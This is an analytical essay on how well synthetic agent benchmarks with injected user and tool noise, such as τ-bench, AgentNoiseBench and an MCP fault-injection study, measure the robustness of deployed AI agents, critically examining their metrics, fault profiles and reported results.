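# Synthetic Noise and Real Conditions: How Well Simulated Environments Measure the Robustness of AI Agents

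## Agents, synthetic environments and robustness scores

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by talking to a user and calling tools, such as an order database or a booking system. Developers mostly train and test agents in synthetic environments, where the tasks, databases and tools are made up and a second language model, called the user simulator, usually plays the customer. The tools in these environments work every time, and the simulated customer is usually clear about what they want. Real services time out and real customers forget to mention things, so researchers have begun adding noise to the tests, such as vague requests, failed tool calls and wrong data. They treat the resulting drop in an agent's score as a measure of its robustness. It is still unclear how well this drop reflects what happens in actual use.

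Testing agents in simulated environments avoids several problems of testing them in real ones. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists cost, safety risks and data privacy, and adds that real situations cannot be replayed. For example, an agent that practises refunds in a live shop pays out real money, and the next agent will not face the same conditions.

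### One task from start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind. It has 115 customer service tasks set at an invented shop and 50 at an invented airline. One of the shop tasks concerns a customer named Mei Davis, whose delivered order includes a steel water bottle priced at 54.04.

The user simulator receives a short private script. In it, Mei wants to return the bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, and she should make both requests together. If the shop allows only one, she prefers the one that saves her more money, but she wants to know the saving either way. She is in debt, sad and "very brief".

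The agent never sees this script. It has a policy document and 15 tools, which are functions for reading or changing the shop's database. At each step it either sends Mei a message or calls a tool, and Mei sees only the messages. The policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to look up the prices, work out both savings, report them and get her decision. The correct outcome is a single change to the database, a return of the bottle refunded to her credit card. The simulator then emits a stop marker, which ends the conversation.

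A scoring program compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced, and searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64", the two amounts Mei asked about. Each check yields 0 or 1, and the reward is their product, so an agent that files the right return but leaves out one amount scores 0. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for a good episode. An agent could still pass after breaking the shop's policy by filing the return without asking Mei to confirm it.

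In τ-bench, the same tool call on the same database always gives the same result, so two runs of a task differ only because of what the two language models write. Yao and colleagues also tried to remove ambiguity from the scripts. They drafted an instruction, ran an agent on it, read the transcript and revised the instruction until they were confident that only one final database was possible. If Mei's script did not settle which card should get the refund, the comparison could fail an agent that had done nothing wrong. The customer is therefore clear-headed partly because the scoring requires it, and anyone who makes the customer vaguer has to make sure the answer key is still valid.

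In the successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the simulated user has tools too. The benchmark adds a telecom domain in which the user holds a mock phone and the agent has to talk them through the repair. Each task combines small program functions that create a fault (turning airplane mode on), fix it (turning it off) and check the result (service connected). Such combinations produced 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. Agents did around 20 percentage points worse when they had to guide a user than when they held all the tools themselves.

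Tying the simulated user's behavior to a phone also made the simulator more reliable. Barres and colleagues put its error rate at 16 percent in telecom, with 6 percent critical errors, compared with 40 percent and 12 percent in the older retail domain. So even a run with no added noise contains some, because the simulated customer sometimes strays from the script. The tasks have had faults too. When Sierra, the company behind the series, released τ³-Bench, which adds document search and voice, it included community fixes to the existing domains.

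### Where noise enters

Researchers usually describe this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a model of decisions made without sight of the full state of the world. In the notation of Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), *EnvScaler*, slightly tidied, one step looks like this:

*aₜ* = π(*hₜ*, *oₜ*),  (*sₜ₊₁*, *oₜ₊₁*) = *E*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*)

Here *s* is the hidden state, which in Mei's task is mainly the contents of the shop's database. The observation *o* is the next user message or tool output the agent receives. The agent π chooses an action *a* based on the history *h* and the latest observation, and the environment *E* then updates the state and returns a new observation. τ-bench gives a single reward at the end of the task.

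In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) add two kinds of noise to what the agent observes. They add user noise before the task starts by rewriting the simulated user's behaviour to make it ambiguous, inconsistent or long-winded. They add tool noise during the run, using a noise generator that replaces some tool outputs with error messages, truncated results, misleading data or padding. The goal of the task stays fixed, and the noise must leave it achievable. Without this solvability constraint, a low score might only mean that the task had become impossible.

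Taken literally, the formula for tool noise in Chen and colleagues means that the generator alters a response the tool has already produced. A refund could therefore go through in the database while the agent reads that it failed, and an agent that sensibly tries again would repeat an action that had already succeeded.

### How developers generate environments

The τ-bench domains took a good deal of manual work. Training needs far more variety, and several groups now generate environments automatically. Tu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleEnv*, start from little more than the name of a domain, such as "job seeking", and proceed roughly as follows:

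1. A language model drafts the tools, with their parameters and preconditions. Submitting an application, for instance, requires an uploaded résumé.
2. A second agent works backwards from the tools to the database they need. A tool for submitting applications implies a table of applications and a table of jobs.
3. Models write the code for both, and other models write tests. A debugging agent repairs the code until the tests pass.
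4. The pipeline maps which tools depend on which, and samples a chain of calls that makes sense as a task.
5. It fills the database with the records this chain needs, plus irrelevant ones as distractors, and runs the chain to confirm that it works.
6. Only then does a model write the user's profile and request, to fit the chain. The database that the chain leaves behind becomes the answer key.

The result was 16 domains with about 50 tools each. Other pipelines start from different material. In *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025) collected more than 30,000 existing tool interfaces and clustered them into over 1,000 domains. Song and colleagues inferred 191 environments from existing collections of tasks.

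The stability of the tools follows from steps 3 and 5. Tu and colleagues require every valid call to return a meaningful result, even off the expected path, so that a missing record never stops an agent from exploring. In their tests, a small model trained on tasks that had skipped the execution checks scored 42.3 percent on τ²-bench retail, while the same model trained on checked tasks scored 50.9 percent. The unchecked tasks included requests such as refunding an order that did not exist, and an agent learns little from failing at those.

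Clean tools return errors only when the call itself is faulty. An agent trained with them can treat every error message as a sign that it made a mistake, and it gets no chance to learn that the same call might work a minute later.

The users are helpful for a similar reason, because the request comes from a solution that already exists. Chen and colleagues, who train on environments from this pipeline, write that its user interactions are "restricted to be clear and helpful". Szot, Abnar and colleagues go further in the largest recent effort, *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), where the instructions state the goal unambiguously and there is no user to talk to. They generated 458,752 tasks across 64 invented apps and kept a task only if a solver program could complete it.

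In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) complain that developers over-specify synthetic requests to keep pass rates up, so the requests read like instruction lists, whereas real ones are short and leave much unsaid. Their own pipeline adds a step that removes explicit identifiers and introduces some ambiguity. Fang and colleagues likewise keep training examples in which a tool call returned an error but the agent still reached the goal. Environments therefore vary in how clean they are, and some already contain a little of what others add as noise.

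Researchers pay less attention to how closely an environment resembles real use. Song and colleagues compare real systems, tools imitated by a language model, and tools written as programs. The programs do best on all five of the study's criteria (scalability, consistency, controllability, stability and explainability), but fidelity to real use is not one of them. Li and colleagues find the same imbalance across the field, with established methods for checking that an environment is correct but little research on how to measure its fidelity.

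### Scores and gaps

The clean score is an agent's success rate on a set of tasks without added noise, and the noisy score is its success rate on the same tasks with noise added. The robustness gap is the clean score minus the noisy score, in percentage points. The relative gap is the robustness gap divided by the clean score.

Agents behave differently from run to run, so evaluators repeat each task. Avg@4 is the mean success rate over four attempts. Pass@4 is the share of tasks on which at least one of four attempts succeeds. Yao and colleagues introduced a stricter measure, pass^k, which counts a task only if all *k* attempts succeed. An agent with a 50 percent chance of succeeding on every attempt at every task would have an expected Avg@4 of 50 percent, a Pass@4 of about 94 percent and a pass^4 of about 6 percent. Avg@4 is closest to what a customer experiences, because a customer normally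 gets one attempt.

The choice of metric also affects the gap between clean and noisy scores. On Chen and colleagues' airline tasks, noise lowered the untrained Qwen3-8B model's Avg@4 by 4 points (from 27 to 23) and its Pass@4 by 10 points (from 52 to 42).

Ranking two agents by absolute gap can give the opposite order from ranking them by relative gap. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that adds noise to existing tests, reports the scores below for τ²-bench with tool noise.

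| Agent | Clean score | Noisy score | Gap in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max with thinking | 87 | 56 | 31 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56 | 30 | 26 | 46% |

GPT-4.1 is more robust than Qwen3-Max when measured by points lost, but less robust when measured by the proportion of its score lost. Neither measure shows that Qwen3-Max does as well with noise as GPT-4.1 does without it, which a buyer would probably want to know first. Absolute gaps make weak agents look more robust than they are, since an agent that rarely succeeds has few points to lose. Relative gaps exaggerate small changes when scores are near zero. On the travel tasks of Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B fell from 1.75 percent to 0.75 percent, a drop of one percentage point but a relative loss of 57 percent. It is safest to read any gap next to the two scores it came from.

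### What a noisy score might predict

A noisy score matters mainly for what it implies about a deployed agent, and people could use it to predict at least three different things.

- **The success rate in use.** A company deciding whether to let an agent handle refunds needs to know how often it will get them right.
- **The ranking of agents.** A company choosing between two agents only needs the better one to come out ahead. A test that scores every agent 15 points too low is useless for the first purpose and perfectly good for this one.
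- **The kinds of failure.** An engineer who wants to fix an agent, or train a better one, needs the test to produce the mistakes that occur in practice. Two tests can agree on a success rate of 60 percent while the failures behind it have nothing in common.

Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. The distinction applies to the simulated user as much as to the noise. In trials with human participants on τ-bench, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026) found that testing with simulated users gave inaccurate estimates of the success rate and exposed different failure patterns than testing with people.

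Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their experiments run mostly in synthesized environments, and that noise in the real world can be "more complex, compositional, and dynamically evolving" than the kinds they model. Researchers respond in three ways, which differ more in emphasis than in principle. Some treat added noise as a usable proxy for real noise, so long as its types come from real interactions and the tasks stay solvable. Others fit the noise to recorded failures, so that the faults in a test match those in real systems in kind, frequency and duration. Still others hold that synthetic tests can help with development, but that only tests with live systems and real people can show how an agent performs in use.

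## The case for adding noise to existing benchmarks

Adding noise to existing benchmarks can test skills that ordinary benchmarks leave out. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) write that many evaluations assume a "clean interface" with stable rules, reliable tools, and a single explicit goal that decides success. Deployed agents have to work out during a task what to trust, when to check, and when to fall back on another plan. A benchmark whose tools always return correct data doesn't reward these skills, because an agent that accepts every result does just as well as one that checks.

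Clean scores can therefore hide differences between agents. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) compares two versions of the Chinese delivery company's model, one trained in clean environments and the other with noise. On VitaBench, a benchmark of everyday service tasks such as delivery orders, the two versions scored almost the same, at 28.6 and 29.3 percent respectively. With noise added to the benchmark, the version trained in clean environments scored 13.3 percent and the version trained with noise scored 20.5 percent.

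Live use would eventually expose such a difference too, but slowly. Suppose a booking service times out on one call in a thousand and a typical task takes ten calls. About one task in a hundred then includes a timeout, so a developer needs roughly 10,000 tasks to watch an agent handle 100 timeouts. With injected timeouts, 100 tasks are enough. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses fault injection for the same purpose, to make the agent's recovery happen on demand.

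Synthetic noise also gives evaluators control over the test conditions. If the tasks and answer keys stay the same, any change in the score comes from the noise or from chance, and repeated runs reduce the part due to chance. The tools in *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) run locally and always return the same output for the same input, and fixed rules generate light, medium and heavy versions of each disturbance, so another team can reproduce the test conditions exactly. When noise is added to an existing benchmark, evaluators also don't have to write new tasks.

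### How AgentNoiseBench works

To build AgentNoiseBench, Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meituan, began with large-scale logs of conversations between users and agents. They annotated the logs by hand, counted how often problems occurred, and kept the types that were both common and harmful. This left five types of user noise and five of tool noise. In their example, a passenger asks how many suitcases a reservation includes, and the true record shows an economy ticket with one bag.

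| Type of noise | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| User: ambiguous instructions | The passenger no longer mentions a reservation |
| User: inconsistent instructions | The passenger thinks the limit is either one or three |
| User: redundant information | The passenger asks the same thing three times in one message |
| User: topic drift | The passenger also asks about meals and aisle seats |
| User: boundary probing | The passenger asks whether an extra suitcase might get through without a fee |
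| Tool: execution failure | The reservation system returns a "service unavailable" error |
| Tool: incomplete response | The record lacks the cabin class and some baggage details |
| Tool: erroneous output | The record shows first class and three bags |
| Tool: misleading signal | A note adds that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags free |
| Tool: redundant information | Timestamps, log numbers and debug messages surround the record |

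Wang and colleagues used the logs to choose these types, but the wording of the noise comes from a search for whatever does the most damage. A language model, the noise generator *G*, intercepts each user message or tool output *x* and rewrites it according to an instruction θ. The generator's weights never change, only its instruction. Wang and colleagues run a strong reference agent *A* on the rewritten inputs (they give OpenAI's o3 as an example), measure how much worse it does, revise the instruction to make the damage larger, and repeat. In slightly simplified notation, they look for

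θ\* = the θ that maximises *L*(*A*, *G*(*x*; θ)), subject to *S*(*G*(*x*; θ)) = 1

Here *L* is the reference agent's loss of performance, and *S* equals 1 if the task is still solvable. Without the solvability constraint, the search would be trivial, because noise that deletes the answer does the most damage.

Wang and colleagues then freeze the instruction and use it for every agent they test. They argue that noise which disrupts a very capable agent will usually disrupt others as well. Their results on τ²-Bench fit this argument, since o3 lost a smaller share of its score than any other model, with both user noise and tool noise. If the search had mainly found weaknesses specific to o3, o3 should have lost the largest share.

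They describe the resulting conditions as identical for all agents, which is a little too strong. All agents get the same instruction, but agents that call different tools receive different outputs, and the generator rewrites those outputs. Evaluators who want exactly the same faults in every run can fix the random seed and replay them. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, is designed to do this to compare different interfaces to the same network.

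It is also hard to guarantee that a noisy task can still be solved. An agent that reads "three bags" in the reservation record can discover the error only if a repeated call or another source shows the true number. Otherwise, its failure may not reflect a lack of robustness. One check is to have people attempt the noisy tasks. In *RoTBench* (2024), an earlier test with noisy tools, GPT-4's score fell from 80.0 to 58.1 while human accuracy barely changed, which is good evidence that the tasks were still solvable.

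AgentNoiseBench also has a stricter definition of success. For an attempt with *n* steps,

success = *T* × *v₁* × *v₂* × … × *vₙ*

where *T* is 1 if the final outcome is correct and each *v* is 1 if the agent's behaviour at that step was sound and consistent with the task. A single bad step makes the product 0. The rule catches lucky successes, such as an agent that believes a false record but happens to make the right booking anyway.

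Strict marking can also penalize an agent that corrects its own mistake. Suppose the agent tells the passenger "three bags", then looks the reservation up again and corrects the number to one. The passenger ends up with the right answer, but the attempt fails because of the earlier step. Many people would call that agent fairly robust. Evaluators also have to mark clean runs just as strictly, since otherwise the effect of stricter marking would look like an effect of noise. The main results below use the ordinary Avg@4 instead.

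### What the noise did to scores

Wang and colleagues tested 24 models on three groups of tasks. To limit the cost, they took a quarter of the tasks from each scenario in τ²-Bench and VitaBench, and ran them with user noise and with tool noise. The third group was 500 search questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two datasets whose questions require combining facts from several documents. These questions involve no conversation with a user, so they added only tool noise.

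The table shows three of the models, with success rates in percent. The last row averages all 25 rows of the published results.

| Agent | τ² clean | τ² tool noise | τ² user noise | Vita clean | Vita tool noise | Vita user noise | Search clean | Search tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56 | 30 | 50 | 41 | 31 | 33 | 29 | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81 | 61 | 72 | 53 | 45 | 45 | 49 | 37 |
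| o3 | 70 | 57 | 68 | 50 | 46 | 44 | 46 | 35 |
| Average | 64 | 42 | 56 | 41 | 32 | 33 | 36 | 29 |

The headline result is an average drop of 20.8 percent relative to clean scores, or about 11 percentage points across the five noisy conditions. Tool noise on τ²-Bench caused the largest drop, 22 points, or about a third of the clean score. Each of the other conditions lowered scores by between 7 and 10 points.

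Wang and colleagues conclude that tool noise does more harm than user noise. The evidence is strong on τ²-Bench, where tool noise caused a relative loss of 34 percent and user noise 11 percent. It is much weaker on VitaBench, where the relative losses were 23 and 19 percent, and user noise hurt at least as much as tool noise in 11 of the 25 rows.

They offer two explanations for the difference. The first is that language models were trained on a lot of messy human writing and can often repair a muddled request. The second is that the tool output is the agent's only evidence about the state of the world, so the agent can't repair a missing database record in the same way. Zheng and colleagues also found that corrupted tool outputs were the main bottleneck for the seven models they tested.

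The other explanation, suggested by Wang and colleagues, is that user noise may look milder because the user simulator is variable and hard to control. A simulated customer told to be vague might still answer every follow-up question clearly. The simulator's errors in clean runs are also a form of user noise, but the gap between clean and noisy scores doesn't include their effect. Either problem would make agents look more robust to difficult users than they are.

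Wang and colleagues also split each attempt into early, middle and late stages, and found that for most models, noise in the middle stage did the most harm. They suggest that agents are still cautious early on and have few choices left near the end. By the middle stage, they argue, an agent has formed a picture of the situation and tends to accept new information that seems to fit it.

A smaller analysis of 50 attempts tracked entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about what to write next. In clean runs, entropy fell as the task went on. With user noise it started high, and with tool noise it stayed fairly high from the middle of the task onward. This fits the explanation, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis shows only correlations.

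The results for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they act, are less clear than the paper suggests. Wang and colleagues found that these models were less robust than others in most scenarios and often built elaborate justifications for false information. *Lost in the Noise*, a study of distracting material in a model's input, also reports that extra computation at answer time worsened results in noisy settings.

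However, the main table from Wang and colleagues shows that reasoning helps in some settings and not in others, so a high reasoning score is a poor guide to robustness. With tool noise on τ²-Bench, reasoning models lost 31 percent of their clean score on average, and non-reasoning models lost 38 percent. Reasoning models also lost a smaller share on VitaBench, but they lost more on the search questions (22 against 18 percent). Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 71 to 48 on τ²-Bench with reasoning switched off, and from 73 to 57 with it switched on.

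The figures for single types of noise call for more caution than the averages. Wang and colleagues report that execution failures are the most harmful type of tool noise and contradictory instructions the most harmful type of user noise, while ambiguous instructions do only limited harm. But on the retail tasks in their appendix, ambiguity lowered every model's performance more than contradiction did.

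Some of the appendix tables also look wrong. On the airline tasks, Qwen3-Max with reasoning scores 58.3 with both contradictory instructions and failed tool calls, 70.8 with both ambiguity and misleading tool outputs, and 52.1 with both kinds of redundancy. Many other models' scores overlap in the same way, which suggests a copying error. On the delivery tasks, the clean score for Qwen3-Max without reasoning is 27.0 in the user-noise table and 47.5 in the tool-noise table, a difference almost twice the average effect of noise in the whole study.

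The samples are also small. The clean airline scores are all multiples of 1/48, which fits 12 tasks with four attempts each. If so, one task going from always succeeding to always failing would lower the score by about 8 points.

These results also come from older models. The newest, GPT-5.2, came out in December 2025, and its successors may handle the same noise better. The most comparable evidence on later models comes from a Princeton study that uses much milder noise.

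### Worst-case and representative noise

Wang and colleagues call agents "surprisingly sensitive to such realistic disruptions" in their plain-language summary for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. The types of noise can reasonably be called realistic, since they come from logs. The noise as a whole is less clearly realistic, because real users and services do not search for the wording that will hurt an agent most, and the logs did not determine how much damage each disturbance does.

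In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) deliberately limit themselves to natural variation and incidental faults. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on τ-bench airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of research questions for general assistants. They injected faults into 20 percent of tool calls, using a fixed mix of fault types: 30 percent were timeouts, 25 percent server errors, 20 percent rate limits, 15 percent network errors, and the rest truncated, malformed or empty responses. In separate runs, a language model reworded the requests with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments but kept all the information.

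Their results reverse the pattern in AgentNoiseBench. Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a leaderboard from the same project, lists the share of its clean score that each of 13 agents kept. On average, agents lost about 3 percent of their clean score to faults and about 9 percent to rewording. The corresponding losses in AgentNoiseBench on τ²-Bench were 34 percent for tool noise and 11 percent for user noise. The losses from user noise are therefore roughly similar in the two tests, but those from tool noise differ by a factor of more than ten. Princeton's *Agent*, the page on GPT-5.5, gives the model overall robustness scores of 0.95 and 0.97 on the two benchmarks, where 1 means no loss.

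Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models handle "genuine technical failures gracefully", but much of this result comes from the test software. In the published pseudocode, a wrapper around the tool retries each failed call up to three times before any fault reaches the agent, with a 30, 50 and 70 percent chance of recovery on successive attempts. With an initial failure rate of 20 percent, the agent therefore encounters a fault on about 2 percent of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). In a task with ten calls, it has roughly a four in five chance of encountering none. Real software often retries in this way, so the design is reasonable, but it measures the agent and the wrapper together.

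The tests also differ in their tasks, models and kinds of fault, so the frequency of faults probably explains only part of the gap. Still, both groups chose how much noise to add, and that choice had a large effect on both results. An evaluator could instead sample faults from a weighted profile of realistic failures, as *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) does.

A simple calculation shows why the frequency matters. Suppose a share *q* of tasks in real use involves noise as harmful as the noise in the test. Then

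expected success = (1 − *q*) × clean score + *q* × noisy score

GPT-5.2 scored 81 percent on clean τ²-Bench tasks and 61 percent with tool noise, so its weighted average is 79 percent if one task in ten is noisy and 71 percent if half are. The share of noisy tasks, *q*, can also change how agents rank. Qwen3-Max with reasoning scored 87 percent clean and 56 percent noisy, so it beats GPT-5.2 only if fewer than about 55 percent of tasks are noisy. AgentNoiseBench provides both scores for each agent, but a buyer also needs *q*, which depends on the company's own users and services.

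Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also report unstable rankings, in a grid game where agents collect keys while the view is noisy and the rules shift. On the biggest grid, GPT-5 mini won 15 of 50 games (30 percent) and the larger GPT-5.2 won 13 of 50 (26 percent), a difference that could easily be luck.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues concede that noise in real use is "far from binary" and does not divide neatly into user noise and tool noise. They want later benchmarks to include intermittent failures, errors that appear only for certain inputs, and combinations such as a vague request followed by a slow and incomplete tool response. They also call for pilot deployments to collect "organic noise", the behaviour of real users that nobody can program in advance. These gaps make it hard to tell whether the benchmark underestimates or overestimates robustness. The search for damaging wording makes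 the test harsher than real use, but a real task that combines several mild problems might be harder than anything in the test.

A stress test is meant to find weaknesses, so it does not need to match how often faults occur in real use. An engineer who learns that an agent reports a refund as complete after an error message can fix the problem without knowing how often the error occurs. *ANI-Gamut* states that its fault rate is deliberately above realistic levels. Developers can also train agents on such noise, as Chen and colleagues did.

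I find this reply convincing for debugging, which needs only a plausible fault and a real mistake. It is less convincing for deciding which of 20 weaknesses to fix first, or whether the agent is ready for customers, because both decisions depend on how often each fault occurs.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by testing several levels of noise. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), a test of assistants that offer help before anyone asks, tools failed at random on 10, 20 or 40 percent of calls. At the highest level, Claude still succeeded on 40 to 45 percent of tasks, while Llama's success rate fell from 20 percent to 8. Developers who know how often their own tools fail can use the results for the nearest level, provided their tools fail in similar ways to those in the test.

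## The case for matching injected faults to recorded failures

Anyone who injects faults into a test has to decide which kinds to use, how often they occur and how long they last. These choices can determine whether an agent passes. If a refund tool times out once, the agent can call it again, but if the tool's access key has expired, calling again won't work. An agent that always retries would therefore pass a test full of brief timeouts and fail one full of expired keys. For this reason, some researchers take the faults from records of real failures and build simulated tools from records of real responses.

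### Fault profiles set by hand

Other tests use fault rates that their designers chose. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) has three preset levels: light, where 5 to 10 percent of tool calls fail, medium (15 to 20 percent) and heavy (25 to 30 percent). It includes eight types of fault, each with a plausible origin. Stale data, for example, comes from an inconsistent cache, and a changed data format comes from mismatched software versions. These origins explain why such faults could happen, but they are not evidence that one call in six fails or that stale data is as common as a timeout.

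The missing numbers limit what the results can show. Gupta ran 320 attempts to compare types of fault and found that rate limits (a service refusing further requests for a while) did the most damage, with a success rate 2.5 percentage points below that of a mixture of faults. With 80 attempts per condition, that is a difference of two attempts. Even a reliable difference would only show which faults do more damage when they occur equally often.

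The duration of injected faults raises the same problem. In Gupta's published algorithm, the injector makes a new random draw for every call, so at the medium level an agent that simply retries a failed call has at least an 80 percent chance of encountering no fault the second time. Agents with the simpler of two designs recovered from 38 of 47 faults, or 81 percent, but that may be more because the faults were brief than because the agents were skilled.

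In *ResiliBench*, Ao, Min and colleagues (2026) used error models with adjustable parameters to simulate how each tool fails. They generated 5,040 tasks from a library of 30 tools and calculated the workflow with the highest expected success rate under the simulated failures. Language models given this workflow succeeded on 62.1 percent of tasks on average, compared with 50.8 percent when the prompt only asked them to reason step by step.

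Parameters make the assumptions visible and easy to change, but someone still has to choose the values, and the recommended workflow depends on them. Switching to a backup early may help when a flight search often fails, but it wastes calls when failures are rare. The best workflow under simulated failure rates is also the best for a real service only if the rates match.

### From issue reports to selection weights

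In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (October 2026), Iannillo and colleagues instead take the mixture of faults from public records. They built MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and interferes with the calls. The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to other software. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server.

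Many MCP servers are open source, and their developers and users discuss bugs in public on the code-hosting site GitHub. Iannillo and colleagues turned these discussions into a fault profile as follows:

1. They gathered 1,774 repositories of MCP servers in September 2025 and took up to 200 recent discussion threads from each.
2. They filtered out duplicates, threads about build problems and threads in other languages than English, among others, which left 57,240.
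3. GPT-4o read each thread and labelled how the tool had failed and how long the failure lasted. It classed 42,411 threads as containing no failure.
4. They counted the 13,824 threads with a clear label on both points, and divided the count for each combination by 13,824. The result is the combination's selection weight, the probability that the injector picks it.

Failures have three kinds of persistence. A permanent failure recurs on every call until somebody fixes the cause, a transient one soon passes without repair, and an intermittent one comes and goes. Pairing these with six ways of failing gives 18 combinations.

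| Failure mode | What the agent receives | Permanent | Intermittent | Transient | Share of profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | An error message in place of a result | 9,075 | 669 | 97 | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | A well-formed result with wrong content | 1,733 | 155 | 1 | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | No response at all | 963 | 167 | 4 | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | A result of the wrong type | 511 | 47 | 1 | 4.0% |
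| Delayed response | The right result, late | 157 | 51 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | A result with small errors | 177 | 15 | 0 | 1.4% |

Permanent explicit errors, for example, have a weight of 9,075 / 13,824, so the injector picks them 65.6 percent of the time. Intermittent minor mistakes have a weight of 15 / 13,824, or about 0.1 percent.

The main advantage of this method is that other people can check it. Unlike with a preset called "medium", they can trace a weight back to its count, dispute the labels, or substitute counts from their own systems.

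In a modest check of the labels, two senior researchers independently annotated 117 threads. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.93 for failure mode and 0.80 for persistence. These figures appear to compare the two researchers with each other. If so, they show that the categories are clear but don't measure how often GPT-4o applied them correctly.

Iannillo and colleagues also had to set some values by hand, because bug reports rarely include them. A delay lasts 30 seconds, an incorrect output has about a third of its words replaced, and an intermittent fault remains active for about four calls.

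### What the mined faults did to agents

Iannillo and colleagues tested 25 tasks, each on a different real MCP server. They ran every task with two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss (20 billion and 120 billion parameters) in three agent frameworks, the software that carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. They ran each combination three times with the injector absent, three times with it present but idle, and three times with it active, for a total of 1,350 runs. Results with the idle injector did not clearly differ from those without it, so the idle runs serve as the baseline.

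A language model scored the answers. With faults injected, the average score for completing the task fell 60 percent, from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23. Most of the drop came from worse answers rather than unfinished runs. Between 88 and 97 percent of runs with active faults still finished, depending on the model and framework, and the score fell 57 percent among tasks that finished both with and without faults.

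The size of the drop depends a lot on how the injector delivers faults. It draws a fault at the first tool call of a run, and a permanent fault then affects every later call to every tool. If that fault is an explicit error, the agent gets no data from any tool for the rest of the task. A real failure might break a server's calendar tool but leave its contacts tool working, so the agent could find a workaround.

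Many of these tasks therefore break the solvability constraint, and an agent can do well on them only if it already knows the answer. Results on individual tasks fit this reading. Scores fell by 19 percent on a unit conversion task and by 97 percent on a task about current trends in games, which needs live data. One agent converted all its units from memory, called no tool, and received 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. Another agent, which told the user that it could not reach the map tool and offered to try a different approach, received 0 on every measure. The 60 percent loss measures how much agents can do without their tools more than how well they recover from faults.

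The transcripts are more informative about recovery. After a fault, agents switched to a different tool 57 percent of the time, tried the same tool again 21 percent of the time, and otherwise stopped and wrote an answer. Iannillo and colleagues read reasoning traces from the larger model in one framework and found none in which the model determined whether a fault was permanent. It usually treated its own parameters as the likely cause and tried again with small changes. In the longest case, an agent retried the same broken tool 12 times in a row. Engineers can use this finding to make agents give up on a failing tool sooner.

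#### Model size

The paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is stronger than the evidence supports. The test compares the share of its fault-free score that each model keeps when faults are active. With faults, the average score was about 0.4 of its normal level. The estimated difference between the larger and the smaller model is −0.009, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.39 to 0.37. The results are therefore consistent with the larger model losing nearly all of its score, or with it keeping almost twice the share that the smaller model keeps.

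Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out an effect in either direction, though they call it "modest". The larger model also finished fewer runs under faults (91.1 versus 95.6 percent), but half of that gap existed without faults, and the rest could be chance.

The design also made it hard to detect any advantage of the larger model. The two models scored about the same without faults, so the larger one was not clearly the better agent. When every tool is broken, a more capable model also has few ways to do better. Both models were small enough to run on a single desktop computer, so the result is weak evidence about the far stronger models that companies now deploy.

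The choice of framework may matter more. Agents in two of the frameworks lost almost a point more than agents in the third, LangChain. However, the confidence intervals reach or very nearly reach zero, and the frameworks differ in how many calls they make, so Iannillo and colleagues treat this result as suggestive.

### What the counts measure

Permanent faults make up 91.3 percent of the profile, intermittent faults 8.0 percent and transient faults 0.75 percent. Agents in use very likely meet a different mixture, because people mostly report problems that persist. Few users will open an issue about a call that fails and then works a minute later. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that GitHub issues over-represent persistent and reproducible failures, so they call the result a stress profile.

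A fault's share of the reports depends on how often it occurs and on how likely somebody is to report it. Suppose that 90 percent of the faults agents meet are transient and 10 percent are permanent, but that a permanent fault is 100 times as likely to lead to a report. The permanent share of the reports would be

(10 × 100) / (10 × 100 + 90 × 1) ≈ 92 percent

This is almost exactly the share in the mined profile. The profile would look the same if 91 percent of faults really were permanent and people reported every kind equally often. We can't distinguish the two cases from the counts alone, yet an agent that retries patiently would do well in the first case and badly in the second.

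In support of the profile, Iannillo and colleagues cite an older study of 520 software faults in NASA space missions, in which 61.4 percent were of the kind that reliably reappears under the same conditions. This support is weak because the share is 30 points lower than the profile's, and because the study counts bugs in code rather than the failures users meet, when a single bug may affect anywhere from one call to millions.

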